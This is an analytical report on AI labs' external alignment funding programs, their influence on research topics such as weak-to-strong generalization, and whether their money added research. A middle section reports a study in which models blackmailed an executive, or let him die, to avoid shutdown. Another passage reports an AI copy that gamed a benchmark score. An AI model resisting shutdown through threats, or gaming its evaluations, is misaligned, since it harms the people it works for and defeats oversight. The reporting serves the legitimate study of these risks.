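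The terms of the fellowships are less clear. Neither Anthropic's call for applications nor OpenAI's announcement of its Safety Fellowship includes terms on intellectual property, confidentiality or review before publication. Both companies presumably cover these points in the agreements that fellows sign, but neither has posted one on its program page.

These terms matter because they could let a company own a fellow's code, approve a paper before it appears, or stop a former fellow from discussing a project. Nothing in the programs' public material suggests that either company has blocked a fellow's paper, but outsiders would see little evidence if one had. Up to 70 of Anthropic's first 200 fellows have no published work from the fellowship. Most of them probably started recently or worked on something that failed, but outsiders can't rule out that the company asked some of them to hold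 back their results.

Professors have some protection against this. Many universities will let a sponsor delay a paper for a month or two to remove confidential information or apply for a patent, but won't sign a contract that lets the sponsor veto publication. A fellow usually has no university contracts office to negotiate for them, and may want a job at the company they are signing with.

Researchers who get more access to a lab's systems usually face more restrictions on what they publish, since the lab has more secrets to protect. Fellows who work mainly with public tools learn fewer secrets, so the labs have less reason to restrict these fellows' papers and could publish the fellowship agreements with little harm to themselves.

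### Weak-to-strong generalization

A lab can also shape what outsiders study without any contract, by publishing a problem that many people want to work on. On 14 December 2023, OpenAI published the first paper from its Superalignment team, on weak-to-strong generalization, and launched the Fast Grants, which listed the same topic first. In its blog post about the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI advertised the grants and said it was "especially excited" to support research on this topic. Five of the paper's twelve authors also contributed to the grants announcement.

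OpenAI had planned to tie the money to the paper even more closely. In the talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* a few days earlier, Burns (2023) announced more than $2 million in prizes for the best work on the paper over the next year, alongside $7 million in grants for superalignment research in general. OpenAI later dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants, so researchers with other ideas could compete for it.

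*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a weak model in place of the human supervisor, because nobody had AI systems more capable than people to experiment on. The researchers first trained a small model to do a task, using correct answers, and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model on those labels and tested it against the correct answers. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do with good supervision.

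They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong result − weak result) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak result)

For example, if the weak model gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. A student that does no better than the weak model scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. The measure is unreliable when the weak model and the ceiling are close, because if they are only two percentage points apart, a random change of one point in the student's result moves the PGR by 0.5.

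In nearly every setting, the student did better than its teacher. There had been good reason to expect a PGR near zero, because the researchers were training the student to reproduce its teacher's answers, including the mistakes. A large model has already learned a great deal from its original training text, though, so the weak labels may be enough to show it which task to do.

| Task | Gap recovered by training on weak labels | Effect of further methods |
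|---|---|---|
| 22 language-classification datasets | More than 20% even with very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students | Raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and strongest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers; above 40% for some pairs close in size | Training through a series of intermediate models helped, especially for large students |
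| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Some improvement, but much of the gap remained |

The large improvement on the language tasks came from changing the training objective to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although the larger students had more capacity to learn them.

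The poor result on ChatGPT preferences matters most for alignment, because companies use predictions of human preferences to train their models. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method central to its own products, would probably work badly on superhuman models without further progress.

The researchers also explained why the real problem may be harder than their version. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, and so may copy a human supervisor more closely than GPT-4 copied a small model. GPT-4's training text also included plenty of human-level work, whereas a superhuman model may have few examples of superhuman work to learn from.

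### How the topic spread

Burns's talk was partly a pitch to academics. He told them that the experiments needed little computing power, resembled ordinary machine learning and required no background in alignment. OpenAI also released its code. Within six months, university researchers had produced at least two theoretical papers on the topic.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) acknowledges funding from a Superalignment Fast Grant and the US National Science Foundation. The theory explains how a student model can correct its teacher's mistakes. The student must give similar answers to similar examples, and enough of the examples the teacher got wrong must resemble ones the teacher got right.

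*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) appeared in the same month and credits Simons Investigator Awards, with no mention of OpenAI money. It began a line of results that *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, compares to Pythagoras' theorem. In a simplified version, error is the average squared difference from the correct answers. Suppose that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, so that any average of two of them is also in the set, and that the correct function is among them. Training on the teacher's labels then finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher. The geometry of convex sets guarantees that:

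student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the average squared difference between student and teacher is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. Researchers can measure this difference without knowing any correct answers, which is useful because nobody would have a full set of them for a superhuman model. But the bound assumes convexity, and real language models don't satisfy that assumption exactly.

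In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) built on the theory that the Fast Grant had supported. They argued that weak-to-strong generalization depends on examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can use, and a hard one, which only the strong model can learn. For example, a film review might contain both the word "terrible" and some sarcasm. The weak model labels it correctly because of the word, and the strong model can learn about sarcasm from that label and then handle reviews that contain only sarcasm. The more such examples a dataset has, the more the strong model can improve on the weak one.

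Later papers looked at the limits of the approach. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) found that current techniques leave substantial room for improvement. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of versions of open models saved at different points in training. Only versions saved later in training surpassed their teachers, and the change was fairly sharp. Their paper, from universities in China and Singapore, cites about 30 follow-up studies by other groups and by some of its own authors.

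By 2026 the Anthropic Fellows Program also included work on the topic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results. Two researchers had first spent seven days tuning existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Two team members, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had also co-written OpenAI's 2023 paper.

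Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the company chose this problem partly because it has a single, objective score. A clear score also attracts academics, since it lets them compare methods and publish improvements. But people and AI systems can raise a score without solving the underlying problem. On the mathematics task, one copy of Claude noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified this trick. An academic field can make a similar mistake more slowly if it gets very good at training one language model with another but the results don't carry over to human supervisors.

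OpenAI therefore had considerable influence over what academics studied, but only partly because of its grants. Researchers with other funding also took up the problem, because OpenAI had published an interesting result and an inexpensive way to follow it up. The grants also supported work outside the preferred list. The influential paper on the first few tokens of a model's response, which also received Fast Grants money, was about robustness to attacks, one of the other topics that OpenAI mentioned more briefly.

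### The blackmail study

When a lab controls the topics, the results don't always make it look good. Anthropic lists a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" among its fellows' projects. The term describes when an AI agent deliberately harms the organisation it works for, to pursue a goal or to avoid being replaced. The researchers put 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers into simulated companies, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails without approval.

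In the best-known scenario, a model learned from company emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It could accept the shutdown or threaten to reveal the affair. Nolan (2025), iAfrica, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* and *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* give the following rates.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
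|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (adapted test) | Meta | 12% |
| o3 (adapted test) | OpenAI | 9% |
| o4-mini (adapted test) | OpenAI | 1% |

The researchers left o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because these models misunderstood the original prompt. The last three rates come from modified versions of the test, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

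Some models recognised that they were doing something wrong. Grok 3 Beta called blackmail "risky and unethical" in its written reasoning, then chose it anyway. In a more extreme scenario, a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most models were willing to when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans.

Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". A real agent would usually have other options, such as objecting to the decision or asking someone else in the company to review it. The rates therefore give little idea of how often blackmail would happen in practice, but they do show that safety training hadn't ruled it out.

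The study is good evidence that labs don't pay only for research that makes their products look safe, since Anthropic's flagship model tied for the worst result. But the study also had advantages for the company. Anthropic had already disclosed in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that Claude Opus 4 would resort to blackmail in a similar test, and this had made headlines. By testing other companies' models, the researchers could show that the problem was not specific to Claude. Anthropic also presents itself as taking such dangers seriously, so evidence of them fits its public image, whereas evidence of a faulty drug wouldn't fit a drug company's.

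Anthropic would give better evidence that it lets its fellows publish whatever they find if it published several of their studies, each showing a serious fault in Claude and in no competitor's model.

### Funding bias in other fields

Medicine has much better evidence on how funders affect results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different funding. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often.

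The usual checks for poor methods didn't explain the difference, because sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment). But a company can run a careful trial and still favour its own drug, for instance by comparing it with too low a dose of a rival. It can also leave disappointing trials unpublished.

Alignment research most resembles a drug company's trial of its own drug when outsiders test a lab's own models or safeguards, because the lab then has a commercial interest in a good result. For example, Anthropic's own model scored best on Petri, a test that fellows helped build. That score may well be fair, and other people can check it because the code is public. There would be more reason to doubt a score from a test that Anthropic kept private.

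Most alignment research doesn't evaluate a product in this way. A theorem about weak teachers, for example, doesn't make any company's model look better or worse. A lab that plans to use a safety technique also has good reason to want accurate results, because it will suffer if the technique fails. That reason is weaker when the lab mainly needs something to show regulators or customers.

A funder can also distort a field through its choice of topics. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai, Grundy and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies from several areas of health research and found that companies tend to favour questions about products and activities they can commercialise. Alignment research could be distorted in the same way if labs funded many techniques that help them release models and very little work on when they shouldn't. Even if every paper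 were accurate, readers would get a misleading picture of the options. This is a better reason to worry about the labs' funding than the drug trials are, because it doesn't require anyone to bias a result.

Studies of AI departments show how common company money is, but not how it changes research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares how large technology companies and tobacco companies have funded academics. It reports that more than half of the AI faculty at four leading universities whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The tobacco comparison shows that company funding can distort research, but tobacco companies were trying to hide a known harm, whereas a professor with a grant from Google may be working on something that Google has no reason to distort.

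Company influence has probably grown since then. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) examined more than 78,000 papers on language processing and found that industry presence among their authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. A few companies accounted for most of the papers with industry authors. The study covered a whole field of computer science, so its figures don't measure how much of alignment research depends on the labs.

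A direct test of funder influence in alignment research would check whether lab-funded evaluations are more favorable to the funder than independent evaluations of the same models. Researchers could do this only if papers disclosed their funding consistently. They could start with the Fast Grants papers that acknowledge the funding, but a grant to some of a paper's authors is a much weaker tie to the lab than a fellowship with a lab mentor.

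### Questions that need inside access

Researchers with access only to a public interface can send a model questions and study its answers. This was enough to discover that models would resort to blackmail. But these researchers can't examine a closed model's internal activity, compare versions from different stages of its training, find out which training data caused a behaviour, or test a model before its release.

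Research on weak-to-strong generalization has suffered from these limits. Burns and colleagues used a series of unreleased models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. They also used a private dataset of people's preferences between ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI released code for the experiments, but without the models and the dataset, outsiders could not exactly repeat the preference experiment, which had the worst results and was the closest to how companies align their models.

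Open models are a partial substitute for commercial ones. Yao and colleagues could study how weak-to-strong generalization emerges during training because the developers of Pythia and OLMo have published many intermediate versions. The fellows' circuit-tracing software also works on open models. But researchers who rely on small models can't be sure that their results will hold for the much larger ones that companies sell.

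In the fellows' work with nine copies of Claude, for example, the PGR of 0.97 came from open models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems, and the result improved by only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect the problem was how they drew out the model's judgements, and a better version might work. Outsiders could have repeated the result on the small models, but only Anthropic could find out that the method didn't yet work on Claude.

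With its Alignment Project grant, OpenAI proposed a division of labour in which outsiders concentrate on theory and new ideas. This is efficient, but it leaves the labs to study their own newest models, where they have the most to lose from a bad result. A larger grant wouldn't change this, because a mathematician with £1 million from the Alignment Project still can't examine the inside of OpenAI's latest model unless OpenAI agrees.

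## Would the research have been done without the labs' money?

A mathematician who gets £1 million through the Alignment Project might have got it from someone else. Additionality is the research that would not have existed without a program. If a foundation would have paid for the same proof, the lab's money added very little, however good the proof is.

A publication count can't show whether the research would have been done without the labs' money, because it covers only what people did with the money. Suppose 65 of 100 Anthropic fellows publish. Anthropic would report 65% however many of them would have published similar work without the fellowship. If 50 would have done so at a university or in another program, the fellowship added 15 published researchers. If only 10 would have, it added 55.

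Acceptance rates don't help answer this question either. A low rate shows that many people wanted the money, but not what rejected applicants did next. A very selective program may even add less research than a lenient one, since the strongest applicants usually have the most alternatives.

Some researchers with lab money did have other funders for similar work. Fast Grants money supported the paper on the first few tokens of a model's response, which Ashwinee Panda co-wrote. The *Grantmaking* page of FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, lists a grant to Panda for defending models against the same kinds of attack. FAR.AI funded that grant from a $12 million gift from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Another grant on the page supports work on weak-to-strong generalization, the topic OpenAI had promoted. Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who is on one of the Alignment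 Project's teams, was also among 23 researchers who shared $15.7 million from Open Philanthropy for alignment work. These grants don't prove that another funder would have paid for the particular projects the labs supported.

A program can also add research indirectly. If Anthropic takes a fellow who would otherwise have gone to MATS, MATS can offer the place to the next person on its list, and the field gains that person's work. A lab's grant can have the same effect when it replaces money from another funder, but only if that funder spends what it saves on other alignment research.

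### The labs' share of the money

The most recent survey of who pays for AI safety is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for public grant-making. The table gives its figures as of 1 November 2026. They cover policy and training as well as research, and many are estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
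| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M |
| Total | About $570M | About $1.85B |

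The totals count some money twice, because some of these funders give to each other.

Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, provides more than half of the expected 2026 total. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

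Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the whole Alignment Project is worth about $36 million, a third of the guaranteed part. Resolution plans to combine theory with small and medium-sized experiments, similar to the work OpenAI says outsiders are well placed to do. This alternative did not yet exist on anything like the same scale when OpenAI made its grant in February 2026.

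Governments pay for some of the same research through programs such as the Alignment Project and AI Forge. Manifund describes AI Forge as a program of two US government agencies that offers universities about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. People who want to enter the field can apply to MATS and Astra, or to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that had made 95 career transition grants by November. These grants averaged just under $60,000, close to the $66,000 stipend of an Anthropic safety fellow, but don't include an Anthropic mentor.

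Manifund's table has no row for the labs' own programs. The sources for *Trace*, its database of more than 4,900 grants, include the OpenAI Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute but no lab's grants or fellowships. The labs' share therefore has to be estimated roughly. Assuming that $20 million of the estimated $25 million for Anthropic's fellows fell in 2026, and adding OpenAI's $7.5 million grant, $2.5 million for 20 OpenAI fellows and, generously, the entire $10 million multi-agent call, the total is $40 million, or about 2% of all the money in 2026. This leaves out mentors' time, computing credits and the undisclosed amount Anthropic contributed to the Alignment Project.

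The share is higher if the field is defined more narrowly. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) puts strictly defined AI safety funding at $220 million in 2025. Anthropic's fellowship, which costs an average of $15 million a year, would be about 7% of that. A firmer total may come from a census of the field's staff and spending that MATS Research commissioned in spring 2026, described in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*.

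Counting the OpenAI Foundation as a lab would raise the 2026 share to about 15%. But the $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and the Foundation's program also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. In June the Foundation said it was finalising grants, but by November it had not published a list of them, and alignment researchers had no way to apply.

The personal fortunes people have made from the labs may soon matter more than the labs' own grant programs. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price when Anthropic went public. If even a thousandth of that went to alignment research, it would be 15 times OpenAI's grant, and a lab's gift of a few million dollars would be much easier to replace.

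### What OpenAI's £5.6 million added

The Alignment Project's first round is the clearest test of whether the research depended on lab money, because the fund was running before OpenAI joined. It opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, set a deadline of 10 September and planned funding decisions for 5–19 November. OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026. These dates support OpenAI's statement that it did not create the selection process, but they don't show when it privately promised the money.

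The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced £12 million of extra funding, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Even so, 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals were not funded.

At the average grant of about £450,000, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for 12 projects, so the Institute could have funded about 48 projects without it, and only 33 with the original £15 million. At the maximum grant of £1 million, OpenAI's money pays for five projects. At the minimum of £50,000 it would pay for 112, but only 41 shortlisted proposals were left to fund.

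OpenAI's money added 12 projects only if it didn't replace anyone else's. If the British government had planned to give another £5.6 million but decided not to when OpenAI joined, OpenAI would have saved taxpayers money and added no alignment research. There is no sign of this in the public figures. The fund grew from £15 million to £27 million when £12 million in new money arrived, so the original backers don't appear to have withdrawn anything. They might still have given more if OpenAI had stayed out, or another donor might have taken its place.

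The extra projects must also have lacked other funding. A simple formula combines the two conditions:

projects added = (*G* ÷ *c*) × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *e*)

OpenAI's £5.6 million grant would pay for 12.4 projects at an average cost of £450,000 each. If a quarter of the money replaced other contributions, and 40% of the projects funded by the rest would have found another funder, OpenAI added between five and six projects. If either share was 100%, it added none. Nobody has published either figure. The calculation also assumes that the Institute used the money for more grants, when it could have used some of it to make each grant larger.

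OpenAI's grant added the projects closest to the cutoff for funding, since the Institute would have funded its favourites anyway. Scientist AI, a project the Institute highlighted, would probably have been funded without OpenAI. It is a system designed to be safe from the start, from a nonprofit founded by the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. A fair assessment of OpenAI's grant would look at the dozen lowest-rated proposals that were funded, though reviewers often misjudge research and some of these may turn out to be the best.

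The multi-agent call is harder to assess because Google DeepMind's share of the $10 million is not public. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* argues that market forces will address some of the risks from interacting agents but that others will "fall through the gaps". That is a good reason to expect companies to neglect the research, but it doesn't show that the call needed Google DeepMind's money, because the other partners already fund research of this kind.

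### What other funders can't supply

Cash is the easiest part of a lab's program to replace, and access to unreleased models is the hardest because only the company that trains a model can offer it. Most of the labs' external programs don't include that access.

Mentors from the labs are the next hardest to replace. A senior researcher at a nonprofit can teach a newcomer to design an experiment, but may never have worked on a model that millions of people use. Staff who put safety techniques into such a model have to reduce harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. MATS Research concluded that people can't study this work outside a frontier lab. Fellows who use only public tools won't do this work themselves, but their mentors can tell them which ideas might work.

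Labs are not the only source of large computing budgets. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for more computing, and in October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, more than the $40 million estimated above for all the labs' programs together.

Giving outside researchers computing costs the labs more than it might seem. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a company filing in which Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. When capacity is short, an hour of computing for a fellow is an hour that Anthropic can't sell or use for its own research, so free use of Claude costs the company close to the full price. The researcher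 gains no more from it than from enough cash to buy the same service.

On these grounds, mentoring is probably the part of Anthropic's fellowship that fellows would have been least likely to get elsewhere, and the stipend the part they would have been most likely to get. Another funder could have provided everything OpenAI contributed to the Alignment Project, so whether OpenAI's contribution led to additional research depends on whether anyone else would have paid.

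### Whether money is what the field lacks

There is good evidence that many small projects lack money. The Alignment Project left 41 shortlisted proposals unfunded. In its first round, grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give away and received 581 applications. Manifund reports that reviewers endorsed 91 of them and 33 received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects got none. At the average grant of about $30,000, another $1.8 million would have covered them all.

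Large funders describe a different problem, a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving writes that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". Resolution's $52 million grant suggests the same concern, since part of it depends on whether Resolution manages to hire. Resolution offers salaries well above those of other nonprofits but can't match the shares that labs give their staff.

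Employers interviewed by MATS Research reported that mentors are scarce too. People who can judge proposals are also scarce. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it does. FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by established experts, because it can't evaluate an open competition. Schmidt Sciences was due to decide on two calls for proposals in summer 2026 and had announced no awards from either by November.

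Chuzeville tries to estimate how much money the field could use. In the model's main scenario, annual funding for strict AI safety jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well that year, and its capacity doesn't catch up with funding until 2033. Chuzeville treats the supply of skilled people as the main limit and calls the model a scenario, not a forecast. Its starting point is doubtful because the $220 million figure for 2025 is well below what Coefficient Giving says it alone committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. If the field is already larger than Chuzeville assumes, it can probably absorb more.

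These shortages affect different people. A newcomer with a $30,000 idea needs money and somebody to read the application, while an organisation with $100 million needs experienced staff. University researchers already have colleagues, students and an employer, so a grant can move them into alignment work without taking up one of the field's few mentors. That makes academic grants a good use of a lab's money. By joining the Alignment Project, OpenAI also avoided competing for the few experts who can judge proposals.

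Anthropic's fellowship uses the scarcest people in the field as mentors, so how much research it adds depends on what they would otherwise have done. Giving up a month of a mentor's research is probably worthwhile if three fellows each produce a good paper, but it may not be if one fellow produces a minor paper, even if that fellow would never have entered the field otherwise. The case for the fellowship would be much stronger if fellows went on to supervise others, but it takes years to find out whether they do.

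### Following the applicants who narrowly missed

Funders often support their claims of additionality with success stories. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes a $143,000 grant in August 2023 that let the research group Timaeus get started. Timaeus later merged with Resolution. A small early grant like this is a plausible case of high additionality, since new groups have few other sources of money. But the story leaves out what the founders would have done if Manifund had turned them down, as well as the grants that led nowhere.

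A better method is to compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. Comparing all winners with all losers would make any program look effective, because the best and worst applicants differ in ability. Near the line, who gets funded often depends on which reviewer read the proposal. If the two groups are otherwise alike, any later gap between them is due to the money.

Economists have studied this question in other fields. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A grant led to about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%. They suggested that the effect was small because rejected applicants usually found money elsewhere. Alignment researchers may have fewer alternatives,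 so the effect of a grant could be larger.

The Alignment Project would suit such a study. If the Institute kept to its timetable, it cut more than 800 applications to 101 in a week, and decisions made that quickly must have involved some luck. The 41 applicants rejected at the next stage had written full proposals, so the Institute knows what they intended to do. They also probably couldn't reapply the following year, because the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. OpenAI's contribution lowered the cutoff for funding, so its money paid for the projects just above that cutoff.

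The Institute would need its reviewers' rankings and a survey of both groups after two or three years. The survey should cover whether they carried out the project, how much they changed it, who paid for it, and whether anyone has used the results. Counting papers alone would not show that a researcher had published just as much on a different subject.

The main difficulty is the small number of projects. Suppose the study compared the 15 lowest-ranked winners with the 15 highest-ranked losers. If 14 winners and seven losers completed their projects, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If 11 losers completed theirs instead of seven, the difference could easily be luck. Combining several rounds or funds would increase the sample.

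Fellowships have more applicants, so they could produce clearer results. Anthropic selects several cohorts a year and could follow the finalists who didn't get a place. It would also have to find out whether they went to MATS or Astra, because finalists who did similar work there would reduce the fellowship's measured effect, even though they may have taken places from other people. Anthropic's public figures on its fellows, OpenAI's announcements and the Institute's report on its first 60 grants include no follow-up of unsuccessful applicants.

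A funder could start with a cheaper version by asking applicants on the application form what they will do if they are rejected. Applicants might exaggerate their need for the money, but a year later the funder could compare the rejected applicants' answers with what they did.

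## How long the programs last

Five of the eight programs in the table started after mid-2025, so a study that followed applicants for two or three years would take longer than most of the programs have existed. Only OpenAI's oldest program has clearly stopped.

| Program | Announced | Rounds so far | Changes since launch | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | 1 | OpenAI dissolved the team behind it in May 2024 | Closed after one round |
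| AI Safety Fund | Late 2023 | 2 groups of grants | First manager shut down; Frontier Model Forum took over in 2025 | Unfinished: spending its remaining money |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Late 2024 | Several cohorts a year | Six months became four; tracks outside safety added | Unfinished: recruiting for 2027 |
| The Alignment Project | July 2025 | 1 | £12 million of new money in early 2026 | Unfinished: grants running, second round postponed or dropped |
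| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | April 2026 | 1 | OpenAI's head of safety left in July 2026 | Unfinished: pilot due to end in February 2027 |
| Multi-agent safety call | June 2026 | 1 | None announced | Unfinished: awards due in autumn 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab grants | August 2026 | 1 | None announced | Unfinished: support lasts up to six months |
| Anthropic Residency | Late 2026 | 1 | None announced | Unfinished: first applications closed in November |

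An average lifetime for these programs would be meaningless. The Fast Grants accepted applications for 66 days, while the Anthropic Fellows Program has run for about two years and is still running. Their average is roughly one year, which is far from either program's length and will rise as long as Anthropic keeps recruiting. Statisticians call a case like Anthropic's censored, meaning that its final length is unknown but must be at least its age today.

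A program can also last for a longer or shorter time than the support it gives each person. Anthropic could run its fellowship for a decade while paying each fellow for no more than a few months, and a fund could close permanently after a single round of multi-year grants.

### How the Fast Grants ended

OpenAI closed applications for the Fast Grants on 18 February 2024 and had promised answers within four weeks, by 17 March. By mid-May, the team behind the program no longer existed.

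The Superalignment team's problems started before OpenAI announced the Fast Grants. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. He also sat on the board, and in November 2023 he voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team who said that Sutskever never came back to work and no longer helped direct it. OpenAI announced the grants about three weeks after Altman's return and listed Sutskever among the contributors.

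The team was also short of computing power. Half a dozen people told Kahn that OpenAI never gave it a special allocation to meet the company's pledge of 20% over four years. They said it got only a much smaller share of the ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra capacity between reviews, managers routinely refused. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while another said it had been there from the start.

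Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One person said it could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team very little until 2026 and still claimed to be keeping its promise. The team's leaders couldn't plan large experiments around such a vague promise, and outsiders couldn't tell when the company had broken it.

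Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that their work would become part of OpenAI's wider research.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a different approach to safety. According to Kahn, it put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories of how to make future, more powerful models safe. The Fast Grants funded research on superhuman systems, so they belonged to a strategy the company had moved away from.

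Within nine months of the launch, OpenAI had also lost at least four of the 18 contributors named on the announcement, including both of the team's leaders. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had posted on launch day that he was "excited to have made this happen", left in April 2024. In August, Fortune (2024) listed Collin Burns, who led the paper on weak-to-strong generalization that the grants promoted, among further departures.

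### What happened to the $10 million

OpenAI has published no record of how many Fast Grants it awarded, whether it paid them in full, or whether it considered a second round. But two of the papers described earlier, on the first few tokens of a response and on the theory of weak-to-strong generalization, acknowledged the grants by June 2024. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which appeared that July, thanks OpenAI for a Superalignment grant to one of its authors. OpenAI therefore seems to have chosen at least some of the winners roughly on time.

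In 2025, when the team no longer existed, the University of Virginia's engineering school still described a project by the computer scientist Yu Meng as supported by a Fast Grant. That project and Chien-Ju Ho's grant at Washington University in St. Louis bring the number of apparent awards to five. Five awards at the $2 million maximum would account for the entire budget, while five the size of Ho's would total less than $700,000. The public evidence is therefore compatible with OpenAI having spent all of the budget or very little of it.

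It is even harder to establish whether grantees received all their money. OpenAI had mentioned annual payments as an option. For any grant paid that way, someone at the company would have had to approve the second payment in early 2025, long after the company had dissolved the team. The university page and the acknowledgements show that researchers had received awards, but they don't mention later payments. No grantee seems to have complained publicly about a missing payment.

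OpenAI never announced a second round of Fast Grants. In September 2025, the program's page still listed an application deadline of 18 February 2024. OpenAI's next comparable commitment to outside alignment research was $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, two years after that deadline.

### The pilot that kept growing

When Anthropic announced its fellowship in late 2024, it planned for 10 to 15 people and did not promise more cohorts, writing only that "if we have subsequent cohorts, they will start on a rolling basis". By late 2026, it had taken more than 200 fellows and was filling places for January 2027.

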